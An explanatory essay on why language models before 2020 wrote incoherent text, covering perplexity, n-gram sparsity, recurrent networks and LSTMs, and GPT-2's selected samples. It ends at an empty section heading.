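# Why language models before 2020 wrote incoherent text, and what that implies about sudden gains in AI capability

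## How a language model writes, and what coherent text requires

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next word or character, given the text so far. Speech recognisers use such programs to choose between similar-sounding transcriptions, but most people now know them from chatbots. Until about 2019, a model's output usually held together for a phrase or a sentence, then drifted off topic, contradicted itself or began to repeat. By mid-2020 GPT-3, a model from the company OpenAI, could write short news articles that readers could barely tell from human ones. The 2020 boundary is approximate, since OpenAI's 2019 model, GPT-2, already produced coherent paragraphs some of the time.

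Language models went from incoherent to coherent text so quickly that people now cite the change in arguments about AI in general. They argue that if the failures of 2018 were a poor guide to 2020, the failures of today's systems are a poor guide to what their successors will soon do. To judge that argument, we need to know why the earlier text was incoherent, and that explanation starts with how a model predicts text.

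### Predicting one token at a time

A language model reads and predicts text in units called tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or characters, depending on the design. Its context is the preceding text it can use to make a prediction. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". Given that context, a good model assigns a fairly high probability to "blue", "green" and "clear", and almost none to "refrigerator".

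The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication. For a text of n tokens, w1 to wn,

P(w1, w2, …, wn) = P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × P(w3 | w1, w2) × … × P(wn | w1, …, wn−1)

where P(w3 | w1, w2) means the probability of the third token given the first two. This is an identity of probability theory, and it holds exactly. It does not assume that language is simple, or that people compose their sentences word by word. A program with the right probability at every step, picking tokens in proportion to those probabilities, would turn out whole essays as coherent as the human ones, although it handled only one token at a time. So the word-by-word procedure cannot by itself explain the old incoherence. The fault has to lie in the probabilities or in the way the program picks from them.

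Decoding is the rule that picks a token from the model's probabilities. In the simplest version, the program assigns each token a segment of the line between 0 and 1, with a length equal to the token's probability. It then draws a random number and prints the token whose segment contains it. That token joins the context, the model computes new probabilities, and the loop repeats until it reaches a token that marks the end. The loop has no outline and never revises earlier tokens, so an odd word, once drawn, stays in the context for everything that follows.

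### Loss and perplexity

Researchers test a language model by running it on human-written text that was not in its training data and recording the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose the text reads "Anna opened the door and left". After "Anna opened the", the model gives "door" a probability of 1/2, then "and" 1/4, then "left" 1/8. The probability of the three words together is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/64.

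Longer texts always have smaller probabilities, so researchers average over tokens. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of its probability. With logarithms to base 2 the penalties here are 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their average, 2 bits, is the loss: the average penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Perplexity restates the loss as a number of options. It is 2 raised to the power of the loss, here 2² = 4, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. (Many papers use natural logarithms. The loss is then 1.39 and the perplexity is still 4.)

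A model that predicted every word correctly and with complete certainty would have a perplexity of 1. No model reaches 1 on ordinary prose, because writers can often choose among several words. Two models' perplexities are comparable only when both models use the same vocabulary.

### Four designs, four ways of using context

An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. A trigram model (n = 3) uses only the last two words. To estimate the chance that "blue" follows "so beautifully", it counts how often "so beautifully" occurs in its training text and how often "blue" comes next. Longer sequences would carry more information, but most never occur twice, even on the whole web, so there is nothing to count. Jurafsky and Martin built three of these models from 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal and tested them on other text from the paper. Perplexity was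 962 for a model that ignored the preceding words, 170 with one word of context and 109 with two. The first word of context reduced the loss by about 2.5 bits per word, and the second reduced it by about 0.6 more.

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and after each one updates its state, a fixed-length list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. The summary isn't limited to a set number of recent words, so information from the first sentence can in principle survive to the last if the updates preserve it.

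An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates, which are learned components that control how much of the old state is kept at each step and how much new information enters. Its inventors designed it to carry information over longer stretches, and it dominated language modelling before the transformer. In practice, it used far less context than its design allows in theory. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) found that a standard LSTM made effective use of about 200 tokens.

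The transformer, the 2017 network design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, keeps a separate list of numbers for every token in its context instead of a running summary. At each layer it scores the tokens against one another and blends their lists according to the scores, so a name 500 tokens back is as directly available as the previous word. The computation this requires grows with the square of the text's length (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021, *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*). This kept contexts limited, to 1,024 tokens in GPT-2.

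### Fluency, coherence and truth

Smith (2017), in *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, suggests that a good English sentence is grammatical, is meaningful and fits its context. A sentence can have some of these qualities without the others, and early language models had them to very different degrees. Local fluency is grammatical and idiomatic wording within a phrase or sentence. Coherence is consistency of subject, reference, facts and purpose across sentences, so a reader can check it only by comparing several sentences. Sun and colleagues list several things that a long document demands, including reference back to what the text has already mentioned, the course of a narrative and the causal links between ideas.

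Coherence is also separate from truth. The passage "The Danube rises in Scotland. From there it flows south to Madrid, where barges load grain for the lower river" is fluent and coherent but entirely false. The sentences in "The Danube reaches the Black Sea. Copper conducts electricity. Mozart came from Salzburg" are fluent and true but unrelated to each other. The change around 2020 was in coherence, and a model can write a fluent, consistent article about an event that never happened.

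Four kinds of failure are especially common in the incoherent text that older models wrote. Each invented passage below shows one of them, with as little else wrong as possible.

Drift of subject:

> The council voted on Tuesday to close the town swimming pool. The pool has lost money since 2011, and money is tight for many young families. Families with small children should ask for seats near the front of the plane.

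Each sentence reuses a word from the one before it and drops the rest, so any two neighbouring sentences look reasonable together. The passage was supposed to be about the council's vote, but by the third sentence it no longer mentions the council.

Lost reference:

> Maria lent her brother a bicycle, and he left it outside the station. When she went to fetch it, he thanked the other one and put them back in his pocket.

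The grammar is fine, but "the other one" and "them" refer to nothing in the passage, and it is unclear why the brother appears.

Contradiction:

> Dr Okafor, an only child, grew up on a farm outside Leeds. She studied medicine in Glasgow and worked for ten years in Lagos. Her older sister still runs the clinic they founded together.

Repetition:

> The museum reopened in May. Visitors were happy with the museum, and the museum was happy with the visitors. The visitors were happy with the museum, and the museum was happy with the visitors.

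Here no statement conflicts with any other. What has failed is purpose, since the text goes on without adding anything.

### Why good average prediction can leave text incoherent

A program given only the last few words would predict nearly every token in the contradictory sentence about Dr Okafor well. "Sister" is an excellent guess after "Her older", as are "runs" after "sister still" and "the" after "runs". The one fact that rules out "sister" is two sentences earlier, and it affects the prediction of only that word.

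In ordinary text, too, most predictions need only nearby words. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three modern transformers at places in real documents where the model, given all the preceding text, predicted the next token correctly and with a clear lead over the runner-up. The researchers then hid everything except the last 32 tokens and lengthened the window until the correct and confident prediction came back. In long documents (government reports, meeting transcripts, chapters of books), 75 to 80% of the cases needed no more than the last 96 tokens, or a few sentences. This figure probably overstates somewhat how often a short context is enough, because the selection leaves out every token the model got wrong, and some of those will depend on distant text. The result also doesn't show that a trigram model has enough context, since the smallest window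 tested was 32 tokens, sixteen times what a trigram model uses.

In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the tokens whose prediction depends on distant text. They compared each token's probability given the full context with its probability given only a short recent stretch. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens became more than about seven times as probable when the model had the full context.

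*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context of long-context models made more than 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost all settings, and the tokens that became easier always outnumbered those that became harder. This seems to conflict with the 10% figure, but it counts even slight improvements, while the 10% figure counts only large ones. Both results can hold if distant text helps many tokens a little and a few tokens a lot. Contradictions and lost references come mostly from those few tokens.

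The loss averages the penalties for all tokens, so it doesn't show which tokens a model predicts well. As an invented example, suppose that in a passage of 100 tokens, 90 follow from the nearest words and 10 depend on something much earlier. If a model gives each of the 90 a probability of 1/2 (a penalty of 1 bit) and each of the 10 a probability of 1/64 (6 bits), its loss is (90 + 60) / 100 = 1.5 bits. If the model improves by using the earlier text, and raises the probability of each of the 10 hard tokens to 1/4, the loss falls to 1.1 bits. The loss also falls to 1.1 bits if the model instead raises the probability of each of the 90 easy tokens to 0.68 and gets no better at the hard ones. Only the first improvement makes the model's text more coherent, and a person could see that difference by reading the output but not by looking at the loss.

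*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proved a general version of this. Let I be the mutual information between the past and future of a sequence, which is how much knowing everything so far reduces uncertainty about everything still to come. Then the best predictor that sees only the last ℓ tokens has an average loss at most I/ℓ above that of an ideal predictor that sees the entire past. If I were 20 bits, limiting the window to 100 tokens would add at most 0.2 bits per token to the average loss. Roughly, this is because a badly predicted token must carry information about the past, and once that token is in the window, it can improve the next predictions. Since the total information is limited, so is the number of bad predictions. The bound requires I to be finite and is useful only when I is small compared with the window. It also applies to the best possible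 short-memory predictor, and learning that predictor may take an enormous amount of text.

Sharan and colleagues present this theorem as good news for tasks like handwriting recognition, but as close to a negative result for natural language. No single short segment of a story contains its main message, yet a predictor that sees only short segments can score well, in part because correct guesses of words like "a" and "the" count for so much of the average. The researchers concluded that average error was a poor measure for training and judging models that need to capture long-range structure.

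A model can predict text almost perfectly on average and still fail at a very simple task. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) had transformers copy strings of binary digits. A model that copies a long string of zeros very confidently also tends to output a final zero when the last digit should be a one. Suppose such a string has 1,000 digits, and the model is practically certain of the first 999 but gives the correct final digit a probability of 1 in 1,000. The penalty for that digit is about 10 bits, which averages out to 0.01 bits per digit. That is a nearly perfect perplexity of about 1.007, even though the copy is wrong. They also proved that, for a wide class of transformers, copying one endless string confidently guarantees failures of this kind on other strings. Giving an only child an older sister is the same sort of mistake,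 one wrong token in a passage that is otherwise easy to predict.

Loss can still be a useful measure. Fang and colleagues found that perplexity closely tracked a model's ability to retrieve facts from long documents when they computed it only on the tokens of the answer. On the remaining tokens, it showed almost no relation. Averaging over all tokens obscures this difference, and training normally averages in the same way. In *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) point out that standard training gives every token equal weight, however much context it needs, and suspect that this is one reason models still struggle with long texts. A model can reduce its loss a lot by improving on the easy tokens. That improvement eventually stops, because no amount of training makes a writer's free choices predictable. After that, most of the loss that training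 can still remove is on tokens that depend on the rest of the text.

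## What language models wrote between 1948 and 2019

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, generated English by statistical rule in 1948, with paper books instead of a computer. His paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* contains six short passages, which Futility Closet's *English by Degrees* reprints. Each follows the statistics of English more closely than the one before. In the first, the 26 letters and the space are all equally likely, and the passage begins "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". The second uses each letter as often as English does. In the third, the choice of a letter depends on the letter before it, and in the fourth on the two letters before it, which is enough to give near-words such as "GROCID" and "PONDENOME". The fifth passage draws whole words by their frequency and ignores their order. In the sixth, each word depends on the previous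 word:

> THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER THAT

A person can write text like this by opening a book at random, reading until the current word appears, copying the word after it, and repeating these steps with the new word. They don't have to count anything, because word pairs already appear in the book at the right frequencies.

Shannon thought that the ten words "attack on an English writer that the character of this" could appear in an ordinary sentence without much strain. That is partly luck, since his method only makes each pair of neighbouring words plausible. The subject of the passage drifts every few words, from an attack to a writer to some letters to a problem, and "this point" refers to nothing. The passage never makes a claim definite enough to contradict. The n-gram models of later decades used the same method with longer sequences, and computers did the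 counting.

### Recurrent networks, 2011 to 2015

Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011), in *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network to predict text one character at a time. It had 4.9 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They trained one copy on Wikipedia, one on the *New York Times* and one on machine learning papers, with about 100 MB of text for each. Each copy took about five days on eight GPUs (graphics processors), and the researchers believed it was the largest application of a recurrent network so far. They gave the Wikipedia copy the opening "The meaning of life is", ran it fewer than ten times and printed the most intriguing result, which begins:

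> The meaning of life is the tradition of the ancient human reproduction

The seven words the network added make a passable phrase, but the same sentence then drifts off topic and mentions a "good boy" and a "her" without identifying either. The following lines move through forests, the 15th century and Jewish cities. Apart from proper names, the network produced few non-words, and some of those, like "un-ameliary", could pass for English.

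The network did order words better than a count-based model. Each trial used seven consecutive words from *Anna Karenina*, with two words of context on either side, and the network scored all 5,040 possible orders. It gave the correct order the highest probability in 34% of 500 trials, compared with 27% for the sequence memoizer, a strong statistical model that relies on exact matches with earlier text.

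The two approaches differed more clearly in how they handled brackets. To close a bracket that opened 30 characters earlier, an n-gram model needs counts of 31-character sequences, and almost none of those occur twice. A recurrent network can instead record in its state that a bracket is open. Sutskever and colleagues tested this with an invented author, ABC, who appears nowhere in the training text. Given the prompt "(ABC et al", the network added a year and closed the bracket. Without the opening bracket, it put the year in its own brackets, as in "ABC et al. (2003b)".

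Neither the sequence memoizer nor PAQ, a compression program that combines many simpler predictors, responded to the opening bracket. PAQ still predicted Wikipedia text better overall than the network did, with a loss of 1.51 bits per character against 1.60. It could do so without the network's ability to respond to brackets because brackets account for little of the average loss.

Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, used an LSTM with about 21.3 million parameters and trained it on 96 million bytes of raw Wikipedia, including the formatting code. He printed four pages of its output. One paragraph reads, in full:

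> Besides these markets (notably a son of humor).

The sentence has a closing bracket and a full stop, but "these markets" refers to nothing and a verb is missing. The sample's structure stays correct over much longer distances. Headers come at the start of articles and "see also" lists at the end, sometimes thousands of characters later, and the network could close nested formatting tags. The content isn't organized this way. Missiles come up throughout the four pages, whatever a passage seems to be about. They are there because the last complete article in the training text was about intercontinental ballistic missiles, not because the sample has a consistent topic.

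Graves wrote that the sample, like all text from language models, made no sense "beyond the level of short phrases". He thought a larger network or more data might make the text more realistic. He also thought it "futile to expect meaningful language" from a machine with no experience of the world that language describes.

Two years later Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, published samples from several small LSTMs, along with code that let anyone train their own. The largest had about 10 million parameters. One of them, trained for a few hours on 4.4 MB of Shakespeare, wrote this line for a senator:

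> They are away this miseries, produced upon my soul

The line has some of the rhythm of verse but almost no grammar. Pandarus, Duke Vincentio and Viola share the scene, though they come from three different plays, and hardly any speech follows from the one before it. Karpathy trained another network on essays by the investor Paul Graham. When he set it to choose the most likely character nearly every time, it repeated "they were all the same thing that was a startup" in an endless loop.

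Incoherence is easier to identify in mathematics and computer code because their rules are strict. Karpathy's network for mathematical text opened a proof but closed it as a lemma. His network for C, trained on 474 MB of Linux source code, often used variables it had never defined, a clear case of lost reference. It also contradicted itself by declaring functions that return nothing and then having them return a value. Karpathy attributed such mistakes to the distance between the two places that have to agree. He found that they became less common in the mathematical text with larger and better models.

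The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg thought that many readers admired these samples for the wrong reason. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models*, his reply to Karpathy, he built a model that counts which letter follows each run of n letters in Shakespeare. Training it and generating text takes about 30 lines of code. With n = 4 the output already read like English, and with n = 10 he judged it "on par" with Karpathy's Shakespeare, though this was one expert's judgment, made without a blind comparison. Some of the quality at n = 10 probably comes from copying, since many ten-letter runs must occur only once in a text of that size, and after those the model can only continue as Shakespeare did. Still, if counting letters gives a similar result, a convincing imitation of Shakespeare is weak evidence that a network has learned anything about long passages.

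The Linux code was a better test. Goldberg's counting model wrote junk at n = 10, and at n = 15 its output jumped abruptly from one thing to another. At n = 20 the code looked good up close, but the indentation and brackets were still wrong. Karpathy's LSTM got both right without being programmed to track them. Goldberg found this impressive, assuming Karpathy had not picked unusually good examples.

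Brackets are among the easiest things for a network to track over a long distance. It only has to carry forward whether a bracket is open, and every page of code trains it to do that. A story depends on many facts, such as who is in the room and who has left, and most of them are true only in that story. A network could therefore close every bracket and still lose track of the subject before the end of a sentence.

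### GPT-1 and GPT-2

By 2018 researchers were training neural networks specifically to write stories. One method from that work is top-k sampling, in which the model's next token is drawn only from the k most likely tokens. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) credits the method to Fan and colleagues (2018). OpenAI later used it for GPT-2's published samples.

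OpenAI's first GPT model, GPT-1, also dates from 2018. It was a transformer with 117 million parameters, trained on about 7,000 unpublished books, which OpenAI chose partly for their long continuous passages. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues presented GPT-1 as a way to do better at tasks such as answering questions and judging whether two texts mean the same, and OpenAI was not trying to build a model that wrote well. GPT-1 first learned to predict ordinary text and then trained further on labelled examples of each task.

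The best indirect evidence of how GPT-1 wrote comes from GPT-2. OpenAI trained four versions of GPT-2, the smallest of which is the same size as GPT-1. In May 2019, OpenAI reported that the second-smallest version performed better than the smallest but produced coherent text less easily than the largest. The comparison with GPT-1 is loose because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages and GPT-1 on books.

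OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, about 300 times as many as the 2011 network, and was trained on 40 GB of text, about 400 times as much. The text came from some 8 million web pages. To avoid low-quality pages, OpenAI collected only those linked in posts that scored at least three on the discussion site Reddit.

The best-known sample appears in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). A person wrote two sentences about a scientist who discovers a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes. GPT-2 continued with a news story of nine paragraphs, and OpenAI's label above it notes that this took ten tries. The first paragraph includes this sentence:

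> These four-horned, silver-white unicorns were previously unknown to science.

The third paragraph introduces Dr Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist. He appears in every paragraph after that, still a scientist talking about the unicorns. He travels to the valley, finds the herd, hears it speak and speculates about its origin, in a sensible order. None of the samples from 2011 to 2015 follows a person this consistently for even two sentences.

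The article still has mistakes, but most are now inconsistencies between sentences. A unicorn has one horn by definition, and these have four. The discovery is new, yet it solves a mystery that is almost two centuries old. The unicorns may descend from "a lost race of people", which becomes "a lost alien race" two paragraphs later. A reader who skims the story might miss these mistakes because each sentence is fine on its own.

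The other samples in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* have the same kinds of faults. In a scene from *The Lord of the Rings*, the dwarf Gimli is among the first to charge at the enemy, but two paragraphs later GPT-2 writes that he had been "in the thick of the battle but hadn't taken part in it". An essay against recycling mentions "packaging materials" four times in one sentence and ends with advice on keeping the recycling process efficient, which contradicts its argument. An acceptance speech for a resurrected President Kennedy turns into a report on how scientists rebuilt his brain after two paragraphs.

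OpenAI listed three weaknesses of GPT-2: repetitive text, unnatural changes of topic, and failures to model the world, such as fires that burn under water. Older models also repeated themselves and drifted off topic, but these problems took longer to appear in GPT-2. The third weakness is different from incoherence, because a story about something impossible can be consistent from beginning to end. OpenAI didn't list contradictions, although the samples contain plenty of them. It also reported that a good sample usually took a few tries. GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time on subjects that were common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but it could do badly on technical or obscure ones. OpenAI didn't explain in its post what counted as reasonable. Early reviewers added that the articles became less coherent the longer they went on.

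### How selected samples misled people

Somebody chose almost every sample above. If a model writes a good article one time in ten, the chance of getting at least one good article is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, in ten attempts and about 93% in 25. A reader who sees only the chosen article cannot tell this model from one that succeeds every time.

OpenAI was fairly open about how it selected its samples. Its post gives the number of tries for each of eight samples, 70 in total. Three samples came on the first try, while the Kennedy speech and the recycling essay took 25 tries each. The success rate of about half clearly did not apply to the unicorn sample, since nine failures in a row would then have a probability of 1 in 512 (assuming that OpenAI stopped at the first good text). In a footnote, the company admitted to "meta-cherry-picking", since it had also chosen which samples to show, but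 said it believed they were not too unrepresentative.

The person who chooses also contributes some of the coherence, because GPT-2 cannot revise what it has written, but the person can read the finished article and throw it away. The unicorn story therefore shows what GPT-2 could do with a patient editor, whose contribution is easy to forget. Interweave Consulting's *GPT-2* (2019), a blog post from the month after the announcement, reproduced the story with its "10 tries" label. O'Reilly's *Text Generation*, a textbook chapter, calls the story a famous example of text "almost indistinguishable from text written by humans". That description fits the story far better than it fits GPT-2's average output.

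Selection could also make models look worse than they were. Researchers before GPT-2 often chose samples because they were entertaining. Sutskever and colleagues wanted the most intriguing text, and Karpathy offered "fun excerpts" from his imitation Wikipedia, but a model's oddest output is not always its most coherent. People who know that a company has picked its best samples may also overcorrect. They may dismiss the samples altogether, or try the model once, get a bad article and decide that it cannot write. OpenAI released several hundred unselected samples, so readers could check. In *Better language models and their implications*, a discussion of the announcement on the forum Tildes, one reader found some of them "definitely not nearly as good" as those in the post, but "still extremely impressive".

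OpenAI picked its unicorn story from ten tries, but that selection alone doesn't explain why the story was coherent. Sutskever and colleagues picked their 2011 network's sample from nearly as many, and it stopped making sense within a sentence. The comparison isn't exact, because Sutskever's group wanted something intriguing and OpenAI wanted something good. But choosing from ten outputs can only find a coherent article if the model sometimes writes one, and the 2011 network could not have produced the story's nine paragraphs about Dr Pérez even in ten thousand tries.

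### From phrase to sentence to paragraph

Samples from language models became more coherent in stages before 2020, not all at once that year. Shannon's word pairs gave a plausible run of ten words at best. The networks of 2011 and 2013 wrote sensible phrases, but most of their sentences didn't make sense. The imitation Shakespeare from Karpathy's network includes a few short sentences without errors, such as "I should not sleep". By February 2019 GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and sometimes a page of them.

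Progress was uneven, however. Coherent passages took more than sixty years to grow from a few words to a short sentence, then less than four years to reach a page. It is unclear from the samples here how steady progress was within those four years, because good examples from between 2015 and 2019 are missing and GPT-1 was not designed to generate text. The samples are also based on different training texts, and people chose them for different reasons.

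Karpathy saw a similar order when he trained a single LSTM on *War and Peace* and printed samples at intervals. After 100 rounds of training, it wrote jumbled letters broken up by spaces. By 500 rounds it could spell the shortest common words, and by about 2,000 it was writing properly spelled words, quotations and names. Themes that ran over several words began to appear only much later. One would expect this order if training first reduces the loss wherever that is easiest.

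GPT-2 was still unreliable in 2019. It could stay on one subject for nine paragraphs, but it might take ten attempts to do so if the subject was unusual. Even the article about unicorns that was chosen from several attempts described them as having four horns.

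## How little of the preceding text the models could use

The simplest explanation for the drift and lost references in the older samples is that the models predicted each word from very little of the preceding text. A model that could no longer use the opening sentence could stay on topic only if later sentences repeated the topic. How much text a model could use, and what stopped it from using more, depended on its design.

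### Why long sequences cannot be counted

An n-gram model can only predict from sequences that occur in its training text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000², or 2.5 billion, possible pairs of words and 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible sequences of five. A training text of a trillion words contains at most a trillion of the possible five-word sequences, or about one in every 300 billion. This ratio exaggerates the problem because most possible sequences are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for a training text to cover. According to *Lightweight Adaptive Mixture of Neural and N-gram Language Models* (2018), so few five-word sequences appear in a training text that raw counts would give almost every sentence a probability of zero.

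Shakespeare's works contain too little text to train a good model of four-word sequences. They have 884,647 words, but their vocabulary of 29,066 allows about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences. Jurafsky and Martin trained a four-word model on them, and it wrote "It cannot be but so", which comes straight from *King John*. The plays contain only a handful of ways to continue "It cannot be", so the model could do little except copy. Models that use shorter sequences copy less, but their text also makes less sense. A three-word model of the *Wall Street Journal* wrote "two hundred four oh six three percent of the rates of interest stores".

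Even short sequences are often missing from the training text. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, imagines a training text in which "party on" occurs 20 times but is never followed by "Tuesday". The raw counts give "Tuesday" a probability of 0/20 in that position. Because the probability of a text is the product of its words' probabilities, this one zero gives any text containing "party on Tuesday" a probability of zero and makes the loss infinite. A speech recogniser that relied on the model could never print "Tuesday" after "party on", however clearly the speaker pronounced it. Collecting more text does not remove the problem. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) gives an example of a valid sentence that has zero probability even under counts from all of Google Books.

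Smoothing removes the zeros by moving some probability from sequences that occurred to sequences that did not. The crudest method adds one to every count. In a collection of restaurant queries that Jurafsky and Martin use, "to" follows "want" 608 times out of 927, a probability of 0.66. The vocabulary has 1,446 words, so adding one for each of them lowers the estimate to 609/2,373, or 0.26, which is much too low. Better methods first estimate how much probability to set aside for unseen sequences. A good estimate is the share of the text made up of sequences that occur exactly once. If 300 of the 1,000 word pairs in a text occur only once, about 30% of the pairs in further text will probably be new.

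The model then divides this reserve among the missing words by backing off, which means using a shorter sequence. If "party on Tuesday" never occurs, the model uses how often "Tuesday" follows "on", and if "on Tuesday" never occurs either, it uses the frequency of "Tuesday" alone. The most successful version, Kneser-Ney smoothing, replaces the word's overall frequency in this last step with the number of different words it has followed. "Francisco" is common in American newspapers but follows almost nothing except "San", so its overall frequency overstates how likely it is to follow "on". Counting the different words that come before each word favours "Tuesday" instead.

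*N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio, 2017) describes backing off as a balance between the specificity of long contexts and the reliability of short ones. The drawback is that the model discards the most distant word first. Goodman gives the example of a model that has seen "Show Stan a good time" but never "Show John a good time". Given "Show John a good", the model first drops "Show", the word that made "time" likely, and backs off to "John a good". It then backs off to "a good", after which "time" is not especially likely.

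Goodman also measured the benefit of using longer sequences, up to 20 words, with Kneser-Ney smoothing. When trained on about 280 million words of business news, a five-word model had a loss 0.06 bits per word lower than a four-word model. A sixth word reduced the loss by another 0.02 bits and a seventh by 0.01. With only 100,000 words of training text, sequences longer than three words gave no further gain. So nearly 3,000 times as much text made only two to four more words of context useful.

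### Why recurrent networks lost distant text

N-gram models treat every word as unrelated to every other, so "party on Monday" does nothing for "party on Tuesday" unless a programmer adds a way to group similar words. Neural networks represent each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. A recurrent network extends this to the whole of the preceding text. At each step, it computes

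new state = tanh(A × old state + B × current token + c)

where A, B and c hold parameters and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Sutskever and colleagues give the example of "fix" and "break". If both words leave a common pattern in the state, one that marks a possible verb stem, the network can learn to continue either of them with "ing". It doesn't need an exact match with anything it has read.

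The 2011 network's state had 1,500 numbers, however long the text was. Each new token could change all of them, so the network had to preserve a fact from the first sentence through hundreds of updates, most of them before anything in the text showed that the fact would matter. Still, 1,500 numbers could hold a good deal of information about a short story, such as who is in it and where they are. The harder problem was training a network to keep that information.

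When a network predicts a token badly, the training program works backwards, calculating how a small change at each earlier step would have changed the penalty. The program uses the result, called the gradient, to adjust the parameters. Doing this exactly for a long text would require storing the state at every step, which was not feasible for 100 MB of characters. Sutskever and colleagues therefore cut the text into segments of 250 characters, or about 45 words, and found that this worked just as well if the segments had at least several hundred characters. But with this method, the network can't learn from an error in one segment to keep information from the segment before it.

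Within a segment, the gradient also fades with distance, because each state update it passes back through multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, 35% of the gradient is left after 10 steps, and after 100 steps it is almost 40,000 times weaker than at the start. If the factor is 1.1, the gradient instead grows almost 14,000-fold over 100 steps and makes training unstable. In a real network, the factor is a table of numbers that changes from step to step, but it compounds in much the same way. The fading is called the vanishing gradient problem. Sutskever and colleagues credit Hochreiter (1991) and Bengio and colleagues (1994) with proving that the decay is exponential, and write that this theory, together with failures in practice, led researchers to nearly abandon recurrent networks.

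Some setting of a network's parameters might preserve a name in its state for 500 tokens. With a vanishing gradient, training is unlikely to find that setting, because corrections from nearby words are thousands of times stronger than corrections from words that far away.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the LSTM in 1997 to deal with this. Besides its ordinary state, an LSTM has a second list of numbers, the cell. In the standard version, each number in the cell changes by the rule

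new value = f × old value + i × candidate

where f and i are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh for each token, and the candidate is the new information on offer. When f is 1 and i is 0, the cell keeps its value exactly. The gradient then passes back along the cell at full strength too, because 1¹⁰⁰ is still 1. Even with f at 0.99, 37% of it is left after 100 steps. An LSTM can therefore learn to carry an item much further than a plain recurrent network can with the same training method.

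However, the LSTM still had a fixed-size state and still had to set its gates before the later text arrived. A gate that averages 0.9 loses information as fast as the plain network in the example. Researchers also kept training on short segments.

### Removing and shuffling the context

*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, by Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues at Stanford, estimated that an LSTM makes effective use of about 200 tokens of context. They trained LSTMs in the usual way, in segments of about 70 tokens, on two datasets, one with 0.9 million tokens of *Wall Street Journal* articles and the other with 2.1 million tokens of Wikipedia. They changed the context only when they tested the trained models.

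In the simplest test, the researchers deleted everything except the most recent tokens. Perplexity was within about 1% of its normal value once the LSTM had 150 tokens of newspaper text or 250 tokens of Wikipedia, so the figure of 200 is an average rather than a sharp cutoff. The useful distance also depended on the word being predicted. The LSTM relied only on the last 10 tokens to predict words like "the", but needed more than 200 to predict words that were rare in the training text.

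Larger and smaller LSTMs had different perplexities, but extra context stopped helping them at about the same distance. The length of the training segments didn't affect that distance either, and an LSTM trained on 70 tokens at a time used about three times that many tokens of context. So short segments probably weren't the main limit, at least over the range of lengths that Khandelwal and colleagues tried.

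The LSTM used word order only for the nearest 50 or so of those 200 tokens. When the researchers shuffled a stretch of 20 tokens, the loss rose sharply if the stretch was the most recent one and hardly at all if it was further back. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect. Replacing those distant words with random text did increase the loss, so the LSTM was still using them, but only as a rough indication of the topic.

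In the invented passage, Maria lends her brother a bicycle. Fifty tokens later, an LSTM like this would probably make nearly the same predictions if her brother had lent the bicycle to Maria. It might still favour words about families and cycling, but it would have lost the information about who owned the bicycle.

Khandelwal and colleagues found a similar limit when an LSTM had to predict a word that had already appeared in the text. If the word had appeared only more than 50 tokens back, deleting its earlier occurrences raised perplexity by 2%, while deleting all of the distant text raised it by 12%. The LSTM mostly predicted these words from the topic rather than by retrieving them. If the word had appeared within the last 50 tokens, deleting its occurrences raised perplexity by almost 9%.

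An add-on called a neural cache made up for some of this. It stores the network's earlier states together with the words that followed them, and when the current state resembles a stored one, the cache raises the probability of the word stored with it. On Wikipedia, perplexity for words that had occurred only in the distant text was 53% higher without the cache than with it. The distant text therefore contained useful information that the LSTM's own state had not preserved. However, the cache worsened predictions for many words that had not occurred before.

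The tests may overstate how much the missing text helped, because these LSTMs had never encountered a shortened context in training. Their perplexity on newspaper text rose by 25% when their context was cut to 13 tokens. Chelba and colleagues trained a model with a 13-token limit from the start, and its perplexity on the same collection was 91, about 8% (0.12 bits per word) worse than the 84 of an LSTM without the limit. On average, then, an LSTM gained little from text beyond the current sentence, though the average could hide a large gain on the few words that keep a story coherent.

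### Looking words up directly

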